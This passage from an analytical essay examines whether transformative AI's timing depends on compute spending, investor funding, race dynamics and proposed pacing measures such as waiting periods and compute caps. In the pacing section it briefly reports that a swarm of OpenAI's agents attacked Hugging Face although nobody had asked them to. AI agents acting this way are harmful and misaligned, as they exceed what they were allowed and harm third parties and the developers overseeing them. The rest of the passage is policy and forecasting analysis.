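Whitfill and colleagues start from experiments, the last of the three sources. They ask what would happen to METR's time horizon if growth in compute slowed down. Let *Y* be the time horizon at 50% reliability, *C* the compute used for training, and *E* the compute used for experiments. *A* is a multiplier for the quality of algorithms, so *A* × *C* is effective compute. The model has two equations:

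*Y* = *F*(*A* × *C*)

d*A*/d*t* ∝ *A*^(1 − *β*) × *E*^*λ*

In the first equation, the time horizon is some function *F* of effective compute. In the second, algorithms improve faster when there is more compute for experiments. The exponent *λ* sets how much additional experiments help, and *β* sets how quickly new ideas get harder to find. Neither equation has a term for researchers, human or artificial.

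The derivation takes four steps:

1. Dividing the second equation by *A* gives the growth rate of algorithms, which is proportional to *E*^*λ* / *A*^*β*.
2. If *E* grows steadily, this ratio settles down once its top and bottom grow equally fast. The growth rate of algorithms is then *λ*/*β* times the growth rate of experimental compute. With compute growing as fast as it has, the adjustment takes only months.
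3. Let *ε* be the percentage by which the time horizon rises when effective compute rises by 1%. The growth rate of the time horizon is *ε* times the sum of the growth rates of training compute and algorithms.
4. If training and experiments each keep a constant share of a developer's research compute, both grow at the same rate *g* as the total. The time horizon then grows at the rate *ε* × (1 + *λ*/*β*) × *g*.

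From 2019 to 2025, the time horizon doubled about every seven months, and research compute also grew at a roughly constant rate. In this model, both can be true only if *ε* was also constant. If *ε* stays constant, the growth rate of the time horizon is proportional to that of compute, so halving compute growth would halve time horizon growth.

If *ε* is constant, a graph of time horizon against compute, with both axes logarithmic, should be a straight line for models that use the same algorithms but different amounts of compute. Whitfill and colleagues checked this using Meta's Llama 3.1 and Alibaba's Qwen 2.5, model families that come in several sizes. For Llama they had some direct measurements of the time horizon, less careful than METR's usual ones, and they inferred the rest from benchmark scores.

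The 30 data points fell fairly close to parallel lines across about four orders of magnitude of compute. A single shared slope explained 91% of the variation within each combination of model family and benchmark. The lines flattened somewhat at the top, perhaps because Meta trained large and small Llama models on the same amount of text, which left the large ones with too little data for their size. Correcting for this raised the share of variation explained to 95%. The estimated *ε* was about 0.45, which means ten times the effective compute gives a time horizon about 2.8 times as long.

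Whitfill and colleagues call this evidence consistent with their theory but not decisive, since it covers only two families. Some of the flattening also remained after the correction. If more compute brings smaller and smaller gains, a slowdown would hurt more than their main forecast implies.

That forecast uses OpenAI's projection of its compute spending up to 2030, which the news site The Information reported in September 2025. In the projection, compute keeps growing at about its historical rate until around 2028 and then slows. AI would complete one-month tasks with 50% reliability in 2033, instead of 2029 if the old trend continued. For one-month tasks at 80% reliability, the delay is seven years. Harder milestones are delayed more because more of the progress they require falls in the slow period. In the version with diminishing gains, even one-week tasks at 50% reliability are delayed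 by seven years instead of two.

The model assumes that only compute limits the search for better algorithms, which rules out a software-only singularity, in which recursive self-improvement accelerates progress without any more chips. Whitfill and colleagues acknowledge this, and describe their model as accurate only until such an acceleration begins. When they added human researchers to the model, halving compute growth still cut the growth of the time horizon by about 45%, compared with 50% without them. But they assumed that the research staff would grow by a factor of 1.6 each year, as OpenAI's had, and AIs doing research could multiply much faster.

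The data from 2026 are ahead of the old trend. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* reports that METR found the company's Mythos Preview had a time horizon of at least 16 hours at 50% reliability, close to the most that METR could measure. A month of full-time work is about 167 hours. Even if the time horizon went back to doubling every seven months, it would reach a month by about spring 2028, a year earlier than on the trend line and five years earlier than in the slowdown forecast.

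This doesn't refute the idea that compute determines the pace of progress. The projected slowdown was not due until about 2028, so the main prediction is still untested. Anthropic's compute has also grown unusually fast. Its spending on compute rose about fourfold a year, against threefold at OpenAI, and reached nearly $10 billion in the third quarter of 2026. With chips improving by a factor of 1.49 a year, its compute grew roughly sixfold a year. OpenAI's compute and time horizon had grown at nearly the same rate, and if the same held for Anthropic, its time horizon would double in a little under five months. But much of Anthropic's compute serves customers, and the model doesn't account for the other explanation, that AI was speeding up the research.

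### How long would a thousandfold increase take?

The three growth rates give a rough idea of how much depends on spending. With *ε* at 0.45, a thousandfold rise in effective compute would lengthen the time horizon about 23 times, from 16 hours to more than two months of full-time work.

If price-performance grows by a factor of *p* each year, spending by *s* and algorithmic efficiency by *a*, the thousandfold rise takes ln 1000 / (ln *p* + ln *s* + ln *a*) years. With the estimates of 1.49, 3.5 and 3.5, effective compute grows about 18-fold a year, so the rise takes 2.4 years.

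If developers held spending at today's level and algorithmic progress was unaffected, the same rise would take 4.2 years. If algorithmic progress instead slowed in proportion to the growth in compute, as in the model of Whitfill and colleagues, it would drop from 3.5 times a year to about 1.35 times, and the rise would take 9.9 years.

Because the rate of algorithmic progress is so uncertain, the table repeats the calculation with a lower and a higher rate. The lower rate is the average yearly gain that Gundlach and colleagues could account for between 2012 and 2023, and the higher rate is the central estimate of Ho, Denain and colleagues.

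| Algorithmic progress per year | All trends continue | Flat spending, algorithms unaffected | Flat spending, algorithms slow with compute |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2.1 times | 2.9 years | 6.1 years | 12.0 years |
| 3.5 times | 2.4 years | 4.2 years | 9.9 years |
| 6 times | 2.0 years | 3.2 years | 8.3 years |

Flat spending is a mild assumption. It involves no bans, developers still buy hundreds of billions of dollars' worth of chips a year, and the chips keep improving. If chips also stopped improving, compute would stop growing. Algorithms in the model would still improve, but more slowly each year. So anyone who expects the present schedule to hold whatever people decide must believe either that spending will keep rising or that algorithmic progress no longer depends on rising spending.

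### Progress without more chips

Good methods spread beyond whoever paid for them, partly because researchers publish them. Some companies also release a model's weights, the numbers set during training, so that anyone can run or modify it. Developers can also train a model on the outputs of a rival's better one, a technique called distillation. In October 2026, Epoch AI found that the best open-weight model was six to seven months behind the best closed models in cyber capabilities.

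Such copying helps progress continue if any one developer drops out, but it helps much less if they all slow down. A follower can catch up with the leader by copying its methods, but going further requires someone to pay for new research. A follower with few chips also gains less from copying if the most valuable methods depend on scale, as Gundlach and colleagues argue.

AI now does a large share of AI research, which is the stronger reason to doubt that algorithms need ever more investment. *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (Chan, Winter and colleagues, 2026) collects the companies' own figures. At Anthropic, AI wrote a low single-digit percentage of approved code in January 2025 and over 80% in May 2026. The share of research and development work that AI completed with only high-level human supervision rose from 1% in March 2026 to 26% in August. OpenAI reported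 that in mid-August its research organization used 3.1 workdays of agents' effort for every workday of human labor.

These figures measure activity, much of which could be worth little. A July note from METR (2026) lists reasons why lines of code overstate the gain. AI may write longer programs for the same purpose, and researchers may have it write code they would never have bothered to write themselves.

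Chan and colleagues think self-sustaining acceleration is possible. They measure the returns to research effort with a number, *r*. Progress speeds up if *r* is above 1 and fades if it is below 1, because ideas then get harder to find faster than the automated workforce grows. Estimates from three areas of AI research, based on limited data, put *r* between 1.2 and 1.9. If *r* stayed that high after AI had taken over all the research, and nothing else got in the way, progress would become ten times faster within about a year and a half.

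Chan and colleagues estimate that once AI systems match expert researchers at today's running costs, a single leading developer could run the equivalent of millions of top human researchers on the compute it already has. Holding spending flat might then hardly delay further progress. How much these AI systems could achieve would depend on how many experiments they needed to run.

### Would automated researchers run out of compute?

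The elasticity of substitution measures how easily one input can replace another. With ten times as many cooks and the same single oven, a restaurant will serve more salads but not many more pizzas. Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, estimated the elasticity for AI research in two ways, with opposite results. In their baseline model, research labor could readily replace compute. When they accounted for frontier experiments growing as models do, the elasticity was about zero, so extra labor would achieve little without more compute.

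Which model is right depends on whether small experiments show what will work at large scale. Chan and colleagues call the evidence mixed. Researchers can already extrapolate some results from very small models, and AI might get better at it. But the transformer's advantage over the LSTM was modest at small scale, and researchers could easily miss a method that helps only in large models.

Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026), in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, point out that compute could run short for experiments, for running the AI researchers, or for training the next model. A developer can shift chips between these uses, but giving more to one leaves less for the others. Training also takes time. Chan and colleagues note that large runs can last three months or more, and it is unclear how far better methods could shorten them.

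People who study Anthropic's progress disagree widely about how much more research labor would speed it up without more compute. In a July note, METR guessed that overall progress would double once researchers became about 3.5 times as productive. Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* put the figure at around 5 times. Anthropic thought that doubling progress would take roughly ten times the gain it was then seeing, which Redwood Research read as making researchers about 40 times as productive. If the speed of progress follows a simple power law, a tenfold increase in research labor would make progress about 3.6 times as fast on METR's guess, but only 1.5 times as fast on Redwood Research's reading of Anthropic's estimate.

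In October, METR estimated that Anthropic's pace had roughly doubled, mostly because of AI. Only months earlier, Anthropic had described the overall gain as "well short of" a doubling. METR's estimate was loose, but it favors the lower thresholds and is hard to reconcile with a model in which labor doesn't matter.

Direct tests of AI systems as researchers are still small. *How Far Are We From True Auto-Research?* (May 2026) reran eight research projects by an AI agent on much faster Nvidia chips. The average score an automated reviewer gave the agent's papers fell from 4.51 to 4.26, so the better hardware did not help. The agent was limited by its weakness at designing experiments. A better researcher would have more good ideas to test and might well run short of chips.

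*TasteVal* (October 2026) compares how well AI systems and human experts choose experiments. Anthropic's Opus 5.0 used experimental compute better when it had more compute for thinking. The most elaborate setup was 1.38 times as efficient as the model's ordinary maximum setting, at 53% higher total cost, but the confidence interval was 0.86 to 2.18, which includes no gain. If the effect is real, AI researchers can partly make up for scarce experiments by thinking harder about each one, although the thinking also uses chips.

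According to The Decoder, Anthropic has described a future of full self-improvement in which only compute limits the pace. At the table's middle rate of algorithmic progress, flat spending would delay the thousandfold rise by less than two years if AI researchers can manage without more compute for experiments, and perhaps not at all if they speed up algorithmic progress. If they do need more compute, the delay would be more than seven years.

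## Do the commercial payoffs guarantee that development continues?

AI progress could slow by years if spending stopped growing, so the present schedule depends on investors who keep paying more. People who call AI inevitable expect them to do so because of what they stand to earn. The argument has three steps:

1. AI could do most of the work that people now do for pay.
2. Whoever supplies that AI can therefore collect a large share of the world's income.
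3. Any company or country that declines to build it will lose to one that does.

Barnett and colleagues illustrate the first step with cleaning a room. A person with a better vacuum cleaner still has to be in the room, but a robot that cleans by itself needs nobody there, so a company can send a thousand robots to a thousand rooms. They expect the same for virtually every job. They also argue that any nation that refuses to adopt AI will quickly fall far behind the rest of the world.

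Current wages give a rough sense of how much AI companies could earn. The world produces about $120 trillion worth of goods and services a year, and workers receive about half of that, or $60 trillion. If AI companies collected 1% of what workers now earn, they would take in $600 billion a year. A one-in-ten chance of collecting 10% of wages would have the same expected value.

### What the companies spend and earn

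In *Follow the CAPEX*, Fitzgerald (2026) counted over $210 billion of capital spending by Amazon, Google, Microsoft and Meta in the third quarter of 2026, 84% more than a year earlier. The four companies forecast $720–740 billion for the whole year. That equals about 1.2% of the world's wages, though some of the spending is for things other than AI.

The two leading companies that specialize in AI models earn far less than that. The table's figures for Anthropic come from *Anthropic's growth slowed and costs jumped in the third quarter* (Nolan, 2026). OpenAI's revenue and loss come from *OpenAI expects $45bn cash burn, says 'enterprise run rate doubled'* (Dina, 2026), and its commitments come from *OpenAI expects to burn US$ 45 billion in cash in 2026* (Radar Digital, 2026).

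| | OpenAI | Anthropic |
|---|---|---|
| Revenue, third quarter of 2026 | $10 billion | $17 billion |
| Operating loss, same quarter | $13.5 billion | $0.6 billion |
| Spending commitments | $750 billion through 2030, for compute | $895 billion, mostly for compute and infrastructure |

OpenAI's loss in the table includes pay in company stock. *OpenAI Is Sustaining Enormous Losses* (Landymore, 2026) gives a lower figure of $10.9 billion. Anthropic also reported a net loss of $104 billion for the first nine months of the year, but most of that was an accounting charge. CNBC, quoted in *Anthropic S-1* (Tsai, 2026), attributes the charge to changes in the value of convertible notes and similar liabilities.

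At the third quarter's rate, the two companies together took in about $108 billion a year, less than 0.2% of the world's wages. Anthropic's commitments equal 13 years of revenue at that rate, and OpenAI's equal 19. Both companies are betting on very fast growth, and both have already grown quickly. Anthropic's revenue was $1.4 billion in the same quarter a year earlier. OpenAI took in $13 billion in 2025, according to TechSpot's *OpenAI made $13 billion in 2025 and lost $21 billion doing it* (2026).

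### How much of the value could a developer keep?

The first step of the argument is plausible in the long run, but it includes no timeline. Even if machines could in principle do any task, investors want a return before machines can do all of them.

The second step is mistaken because what AI is worth to society is different from what a developer can charge for it. Suppose a company pays a translator $20 a page and AI can do the same job for one cent. If only one developer has such an AI, it might charge $15. If five developers have one, they will undercut each other until the price is close to a cent. Society saves nearly $20 a page either way, but with five developers almost all of the saving goes to the customer.

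So today's wages may greatly overstate what AI companies can collect. They could also understate it, because an economy that grew ten times faster would soon produce far more than $120 trillion a year. Either way, a developer's payoff depends on how many rivals it has and how closely their products match its own.

There are already signs of this. Anthropic reported that price cuts and discounts reduced its revenue by about $600 million between the second and third quarters. Its revenue still rose by $5.4 billion, so lower prices cost it about a tenth of the growth it would otherwise have had. Nolan suggests that rivals' price cuts may be part of the reason.

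Suppliers also take a share. Anthropic made an operating profit of $974 million in the second quarter and a loss of $567 million in the third. It blamed the loss mainly on short-term compute contracts, which cost much more than its multiyear deals. It also recorded $2 billion in charges for a program that matches employees' donations.

Slow adoption reduces the payoff further. Before a bank can replace a department with AI, it has to reorganize the work, check that the results are reliable and satisfy its regulators. Meanwhile, the developer is paying for its chips. If investors require 12% a year, $100 of profit is worth $71 today if it arrives in three years, but only $32 if it arrives in ten. Google, which spends about 65% of its technical investment on servers and networking equipment, expects that equipment to last six years. If the profits take ten years, the company will have to replace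 today's servers before recovering their cost.

OpenAI's recent sales show that revenue can stall while AI keeps improving. Its annualized revenue, a year's sales at the current pace, was about $50 billion at the end of November. That was unchanged from two months earlier, and quarterly performance was nearly 20% below the company's projections, according to EconoTimes' *OpenAI's Annualized Revenue Holds at About $50 Billion Through November* (2026). Slow adoption could explain this, but so could customers moving to Anthropic. OpenAI still expects its revenue to triple in 2027.

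Low profits may not stop a company from investing, however. Chittum (2026) reports in *Why Big Tech earnings are a crucial report card* that some of Alphabet's investors fear AI will eat into Google's search business. Search revenue grew 12% in the third quarter, below the 15% analysts had expected. A company in that position might build AI to protect its existing business, even if it expected little additional profit from AI.

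### Why companies might race when all of them would gain from slowing down

The third step assumes that somebody else is building advanced AI, because a country can't fall behind rivals that have all agreed to wait. A country can also adopt AI without developing it, although it may not want to depend on a foreign supplier. It is harder to tell whether companies would keep racing even if all of them would be better off going slower.

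*Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (Gan 2026) models three companies that each divide their compute between research on stronger AI, safety research and serving customers. The model covers the period from AI that automates machine learning engineering to top-expert-dominating AI. A catastrophe caused by any one company destroys the value of all three. If they avoid catastrophe, one of them wins a commercial prize, and a company improves its odds by reaching top-expert-dominating AI earlier. A company that gets there a year ahead of two evenly matched rivals wins 55% of the time, compared with a third if all three arrive together.

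Let *V* be the proportion by which the chance of avoiding catastrophe rises if every company takes a month longer. Let *r* be the proportion of the payoff that a company loses by waiting a month, *N* the number of companies, and *π* the prize's share of their combined value. Finally, *κ* measures how much a month's head start improves a company's odds. Gan's condition for slowing down then follows in four steps:

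1. If one company delays by a month, the chance of avoiding catastrophe rises by only *V*/*N*, because its rivals are as dangerous as before.
2. The delay costs that company *r* for the wait, plus *κ*(*N* − 1)*π*/*N* because its rivals are now more likely to win the prize.
3. It therefore accepts the delay only if *V*/*N* is at least *r* + *κ*(*N* − 1)*π*/*N*. Multiplying by *N* gives *V* ≥ *Nr* + *κ*(*N* − 1)*π*.
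4. If a common limit delays all of the companies together, they get the whole of *V* and nobody's odds change. The delay is worthwhile for them if *V* ≥ *r*.

Gan sets *r* at 0.25% a month, *κ* at 0.075 and *π* at one half. A company deciding alone will then delay only if *V* is at least 8.25%, while the companies together would accept a delay if *V* is at least 0.25%. If a month's delay improves the chance of avoiding catastrophe by 3%, each company will refuse to delay alone, but all three would gain from a rule requiring them to delay. The rule would leave them worse off if *V* were below 0.25%, and they would delay without it if *V* were above 8.25%.

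In the main example, the three companies race through the period in 18 months, with a 75% chance of catastrophe. The shared limit that maximizes their total payoff stretches the period to 69 months and reduces the chance of catastrophe to 6%. If the limit can delay arrival by at most a year, the chance of catastrophe is 47%.

By Gan's payoff formula, the companies' combined expected payoff is about 3.3 times as large under the best common limit as in the race. If AI is less dangerous, with a 25% chance of catastrophe at full speed, the gain is only about 19%. If safety research taught the companies nothing, a limit would not help them, because waiting would only prolong their exposure to danger.

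These figures illustrate the mechanism but aren't a forecast. Gan took the 75% from a worked example by the AI Futures Project, and notes that surveys of AI researchers have found medians of 5–10%. He also assumed that racing companies spend half their compute on research and set *κ* to match, so the model isn't evidence that competition for a prize is the real reason companies move fast. If the chance of catastrophe at full speed is below about 12%, companies in the model would spend at least half their compute on research even without a prize.

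The model does show that the companies can all want a limit even when the prize is large enough to keep each of them from stopping alone.

### Liability and regulation

Governments can change these payoffs. In Gan's main example, each company uses 50% of its compute for research and counts only a third of the danger that its research adds for the others. If liability law made each company count all of that danger, the companies would cut research to about 3% of their compute. The chance of catastrophe would fall from 75% to 33%, even though they would still be competing for the prize.

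Real liability would probably have a weaker effect. A company can't pay more in damages than its assets are worth, and after a large enough catastrophe there might be no court to make it pay. Liability gives companies a stronger incentive to prevent smaller accidents, where victims can identify the company responsible and collect damages.

Safety rules may reduce danger without slowing companies down. In Gan's model, requiring every company to spend 25% of its compute on safety, instead of 5%, lowers the chance of catastrophe from 75% to 54%. But the companies also raise their research spending from 50% to 75% of compute, because faster progress is now less dangerous and still helps them win. The extra compute for safety and research would otherwise have served customers, so in reality the companies would lose revenue, but the model doesn't include that loss.

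Regulation can also increase the commercial payoff. If a license is so expensive that only two companies can afford one, those two face less competition and can charge more. A rule meant to restrain AI developers could therefore attract more investment to the ones that remain.

### Could the money stop?

Gan's model assumes that compute doubles every six months however slowly AI improves. Real investors might not be so patient.

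The largest technology companies used to pay for data centers out of their profits. In the third quarter, Amazon, Google and Meta all had negative free cash flow (the cash left after capital spending), broadly as Epoch AI had projected. Over the previous 12 months, those three and Microsoft together had $62 billion of free cash flow, down from $209 billion a year earlier.

Large technology companies are now making more use of other people's money. Meta, for example, owns 20% of data center projects in Louisiana and Texas that will cost $41 billion, and has agreed to lease them once they are ready in 2028 and 2029. Google had $924 billion of future purchase commitments at the end of the third quarter. Contracts like these keep orders coming for a while after investors lose enthusiasm, but they also make disappointing revenue more dangerous for a company.

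Investors were already nervous in October. Alphabet's shares fell almost 13% after its results, the worst day in the company's history, even though its cloud revenue had more than doubled. Amazon's shares fell about 7%. Microsoft's rose about 4%, and its chief financial officer, Amy Hood, said that demand still exceeded supply.

The Information's *OpenAI Expects Cash Burn to Surge to $45 Billion This Year* (2026) reports that the company expects to burn about 80% more cash in 2026 than it had earlier forecast. OpenAI was still trying to close a $20 billion funding round in early December. Dina notes that it has no credit rating from the major agencies, which makes borrowing expensive. Yet Anthropic had raised more than $100 billion by selling shares to the public in November. Investors were still funding AI, but they were selective about which company to back.

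The Information also reported unsold Nvidia servers and falling rental rates. Lower rates hurt chip owners but help the developers who rent from them. If a data center company goes bankrupt, its creditors can sell the chips, so a crash would slow the growth of compute without destroying the existing supply.

Funding for AI has collapsed before. In 1973 the mathematician James Lighthill wrote a damning review for a British research council, and the British government cut most of its support for the field. The US military's research agency cut back during the 1970s too. Funding returned in the early 1980s for expert systems, which are programs that apply rules gathered from specialists. In 1987 the market for the computers built to run them collapsed. The US government's Strategic Computing Initiative spent about $1 billion in the same decade, partly out of fear of Japan. The AI Now Institute,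 a research group critical of the AI industry, says the initiative failed even by the initiative's own standards.

These collapses, known as AI winters, did not end the field. Some researchers kept working on neural networks with little money, and investment surged after a neural network easily won an image-recognition contest in 2012. Nobody knows how much sooner that would have happened with steady funding. If the timing depended on when computing became cheap enough, as Dafoe argues, the winters may have caused little delay. But the most advanced AI now depends on enormous budgets, so losing funding today could cause a longer delay.

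The industry is also better protected than it was in 1987, because it has far more paying customers. OpenAI and Anthropic could survive by cutting back on research and selling their existing models, but that would slow progress toward transformative AI.

In *Despite the risks, this is the best chance to jump*, the LessWrong user wolajacy (2026) argues against pausing AI development because investment is fragile. In this account, only two basic forces push AI forward: Moore's law in the long run and growing investment in the short run. Investment depends on momentum, the cost of debt and market sentiment. wolajacy expects that lost momentum will be hard to regain, so a pause "probably equals an AI winter". wolajacy also thinks that never developing superintelligence would be worse than a moderate risk of extinction, and therefore wants to go ahead while funding is available.

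The fear that a pause would scare investors away for decades is an argument for building AI quickly, but it contradicts the claim that nobody can change the arrival date. If a pause would have that effect, the date depends on a choice that people could make. Someone can consistently believe that one company's pause would achieve nothing and that a general pause would go too far. But they can't consistently oppose a general pause on the grounds that AI would arrive at the same time anyway and also that it might never arrive.

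Grace (2026), in *Live disagreements with people around me*, thinks there is little risk that a stop to AI development would last an extremely long time. She compares the worry to that of someone on fire who doesn't want the flames put out in case they can never get warm again. If AI is as valuable as its supporters believe, she reasons, people are unlikely to forget about it.

Investors came back after both AI winters, which supports Grace's view that they wouldn't leave permanently. But wolajacy could be wrong about "never" and right that a pause would delay AI by longer than anyone planned. A two-year pause might delay AI by five years if lenders and chipmakers took another three to return. wolajacy also leaves out better algorithms. If AI can improve algorithms without much more compute, progress depends less on investors.

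Investors could also slow AI without any pause. On November 21, another LessWrong user, Pretentious Penguin (2026), asked in *How likely is financial market skepticism to substantially delay ASI?* whether investors might be unwilling to pay for the compute even if continued investment would produce superintelligence in one to five years. The user had noticed the stock market falling on the same day as remarkable news about AI in mathematics. The question had no replies, but the possibility is real, since a technology can be feasible and enormously valuable and still be delayed by a lack of funding.

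### When belief in inevitability brings AI closer

A belief that transformative AI is inevitable can fulfill itself through investment. Suppose an investor can put $100 into a data center that will return $300 if transformative AI arrives within ten years, and nothing otherwise. Ignoring interest, this is worthwhile if the chance of arrival is above one in three. With the same technology, that chance might be 50% if most investors expect transformative AI and fund it, but 10% if most hold back. Each investor is then right to do what most others are doing, so either belief leads people to act in a way that makes it more likely to come true.

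The AI Now Institute argues that companies keep investors funding compute by repeatedly telling them that AGI is close. According to one report the institute cites, OpenAI's agreement with Microsoft defined AGI as AI that can create $100 billion in profits.

The belief that AI development is inevitable also helps with recruitment, because an engineer with doubts about automating everyone's job may decide that refusing to help would make no difference. Barnett and colleagues end their essay with "We're hiring software engineers," after saying that the only real choice is whether to speed up the automation of work or wait for others to start it.

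Similarly, a legislator who thinks nobody can slow AI has little reason to spend time on a law or treaty, and without one, companies keep racing. The AI Now Institute argues that the idea of an unstoppable race gives governments an excuse not to act. It also blames people who warn about extinction for encouraging the US to race against China by describing AI as extremely powerful. But some of those people are asking for an international agreement to slow down, so the same warning can also support restraint.

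Expectations can speed up a technology that is within reach, but they can't make an unworkable method work. The Strategic Computing Initiative failed despite money, official support and fear of a foreign rival.

O'Sullivan and the AI Now Institute both point out who profits from this belief, but that doesn't make it false. When people stand to profit from a claim, that is a reason to give their word less weight and to look for evidence that doesn't depend on trusting them.

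A company's spending is somewhat better evidence of what it expects than its statements are, because it loses money if it is wrong. Anthropic's $895 billion of commitments suggest that its managers expect demand to keep growing. But they could be mistaken, and they would also have reason to spend heavily if they only expected their rivals to do so.

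## How much later would advanced AI arrive if one company or one country held back?

When a leading AI company slows down, most of its customers could switch to a rival within days, because they use its models over the internet. Some of its engineers might leave for a company that is still working at full speed. Investors can fund a competitor instead, and data center owners can rent out any chips the company gives up. Rivals can therefore make up some of the lost progress, so advanced AI is delayed by less than the company's own work is.

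If the leader slows down, its rivals can slow down too, because they have less to copy. They learn from the leader by reading its papers, hiring its staff and training on its models' outputs.

Let *d* be the leader's delay and *L* its lead over the next company. Let *g* be the time the next company gains by taking over customers, staff and chips, and *c* the time it loses because it has less to copy. The leader now arrives *d* later than planned, and the follower arrives *L* − *g* + *c* after the leader's original date. The arrival date moves by whichever is smaller:

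shift = min(*d*, *L* − *g* + *c*)

Suppose the leader has a three-month lead and waits six months. If the wait speeds the follower up by one month in some ways and slows it down by two in others, advanced AI arrives four months later than it would have. If the wait speeds the follower up by two months and doesn't slow it down at all, advanced AI arrives one month later.

Nobody has measured *g* or *c*, but OpenAI's setbacks in 2026 give a rough idea of what happens when one company is delayed. Parrack (2026) reports in *Can the US Afford to Pace the Frontier?* that failed training runs, forced pauses and a cancelled release set OpenAI back by weeks to months. Yet in early November, METR estimated that Anthropic was progressing at about twice its historical rate. The frontier kept advancing, as expected under replacement, though nobody knows how fast Anthropic would have progressed without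 OpenAI's setbacks.

Replacement also depends on the money staying in AI. If a pause frightened investors away from the whole industry, as wolajacy fears, rivals would lose funding too, and *g* would be negative.

A company that slows down might persuade others to follow. Amodei calls this a "Race to the Top". He asks new recruits to tell the companies they turned down which responsible practice attracted them to Anthropic, and says those companies then take much more interest in that practice. He admits that this works best for the leading company, and that "being ahead also accelerates the field". In *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, Mowshowitz (2026) objects that Anthropic's strategy also induces others to race to superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than any person. In that case, rivals might feel less pressure to hurry if Anthropic slowed down.

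### The push for pacing in 2026

By the summer of 2026, people at the leading companies were openly discussing a slowdown. In July, employees of AI companies released a statement called *Pacing the Frontier*. Leo Gao of OpenAI commented on it that "no individual actor is willing to stop unilaterally". John Schulman, chief scientist of Thinking Machines, wanted companies to start designing ways to coordinate before the US government got involved.

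In September, Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, gave two reasons to slow down. AI had been advancing much faster since about the summer, mainly because it was helping to build its own successors. And a swarm of OpenAI's agents had attacked Hugging Face, a website where developers share AI models, although nobody had asked them to. Amodei proposed three steps:

1. Each leading company gives outside evaluators roughly the access that an employee has.
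2. Companies in democratic countries agree on safety standards and limits on the rate of progress.
3. Democratic governments try to coordinate with authoritarian ones.

Anthropic committed only to the first step. Amodei thought even "an extra year or two" before AI became critically capable could greatly reduce the danger, if companies used the time well.

Karpf (2026) reported in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?* that Sam Altman of OpenAI and Elon Musk both responded favorably. Karpf questioned whether the industry should regulate itself, and noted that Anthropic was winning the race that Amodei wanted to slow. A common limit suits the leading company because it can slow down without giving up its lead.

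On November 30, Amodei proposed principles for a US law, including a waiting period of perhaps 60 to 90 days before a company may use a significantly more capable model to help build future ones. He also announced steps that Anthropic would take alone. It had postponed its next model's pretraining, the first and largest stage of training, from November to January, a delay of at least six weeks. Rojas (2026), in *Anthropic delays next frontier Claude model pretraining to January*, reports that no particular incident led to the delay. Anthropic wanted time to improve its security and its alignment work, which aims to make AI behave as intended, and it moved more than 100 technical staff to safety projects. It also adopted a 14-day waiting period. Gangwar (2026), in *Anthropic has delayed its next Claude model by at least six weeks*, asked whether anyone else would slow down.

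More safety work doesn't necessarily delay advanced AI. Gan (2026), in *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute*, models a company that divides its compute among customers, safety research and research on stronger AI. Moving compute from customers to safety research doesn't change when any capability arrives, and in the main example it lowers the chance of catastrophe from 75% to 51%. Capabilities arrive later only if the compute comes from research on stronger AI. Anthropic took its 100 staff from the teams that build stronger models, so that move probably slowed its progress somewhat.

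### Estimates of the delay

The AI Futures Project has built a model of takeoff, the period in which AI takes over AI research and progress speeds up. In December, Lifland used it to estimate the effect of Amodei's proposals. *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days* (Gould and Bostock, 2026) uses the same model, with superintelligence as the milestone. *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation* (Larsen and Dean, 2026) estimates the effect of a cap on research that makes AI more capable. Its milestone is the intelligence explosion, a period of very fast progress as AI improves AI.

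| Measure | Who complies | Milestone that moves | Delay | Estimate by |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One training run starts six weeks late | Anthropic | Dangerous capabilities | 2–3 days | Lifland |
| 14-day wait at every new model | The leading developer, throughout takeoff | Superhuman AI researcher | About 2 weeks | Lifland |
| Same | Same | Top-expert-dominating AI | About 4 weeks | Lifland |
| 14-day wait | The leading developer | Superintelligence | 37 days | Gould and Bostock |
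| 60- to 90-day wait from January 2027 | All leading developers, at every small improvement | Superhuman AI researcher | About 2 months | Lifland |
| Same | Same | Top-expert-dominating AI | 3.5–5 months | Lifland |
| 60-day wait | All leading developers | Superintelligence | 126 days | Gould and Bostock |
| At most 15% of compute for capabilities research, from January 2027 | All leading developers | Intelligence explosion | About a year | Larsen and Dean |

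The takeoff model follows a leading developer and doesn't account for a rival taking its place. When only one company complies, the figures therefore measure how much later that company would reach the milestone. If Anthropic's 14-day wait delays it by four weeks but a rival is only two weeks behind, the milestone is reached about two weeks later.

Lifland's figures are close to Gould and Bostock's, but this is weak confirmation because both sets come from the same model. By either set of figures, a waiting period of 60 to 90 days falls well short of the year or two Amodei hoped for.

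### Why a late training run costs days and a repeated wait costs months

When a company postpones a training run by six weeks, its staff and AI agents keep testing ideas with the best model they already have, and the delayed run can use whatever they discover. The company loses only the extra help it would have had from the new model during those six weeks.

Suppose the new model would make research 6% faster than the old one. If the company uses the old model for another 42 days, it loses about two and a half days of progress. Lifland thinks the published estimate of two to three days is slightly too low, but the speedup would have to be far larger than 6% for the delay to approach 42 days.

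During a waiting period, researchers can still use a slightly older model, which is why Gould and Bostock find only a modest effect. But the slowdown recurs with every new model. Slower research delays the next model, which in turn delays the one after it.

A simple equation shows how this builds up. Let *A* be the amount by which the newest model speeds up research, and let *k* set how quickly that help leads to better models. If researchers have to use the model that was newest *W* months ago, then:

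d*A*/d*t* = *k* × *A*(*t* − *W*)

If *A* grows at a steady rate *λ*, substituting *A* = e^(*λt*) gives *λ* = *k* × e^(−*λW*). A longer wait slows growth for as long as the rule lasts. Suppose *A* would double every six months without a rule, so three doublings would take 18 months. With a two-month wait, each doubling takes about 7.3 months and three take nearly 22 months, a delay of almost four months. A two-week wait delays the third doubling by about four weeks.

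The six-month doubling time is only an illustration, and the full takeoff model is more complicated. But the equation shows why later milestones are delayed more. The delay grows with each doubling, and a two-month-old model is further behind the newest one when models improve quickly. In *How to pace the US frontier*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) suggested a much longer lag, with companies allowed to use only models that finished training at least nine months earlier. In the simple equation, that would add about 14 months to the three doublings.

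### What a compute cap would do

In *Comparing AI R&D compute caps and deployment lags*, elifland and romeo (2026) would ideally combine a compute cap with a deployment lag, because the cap slows research at once while the lag has more effect later.

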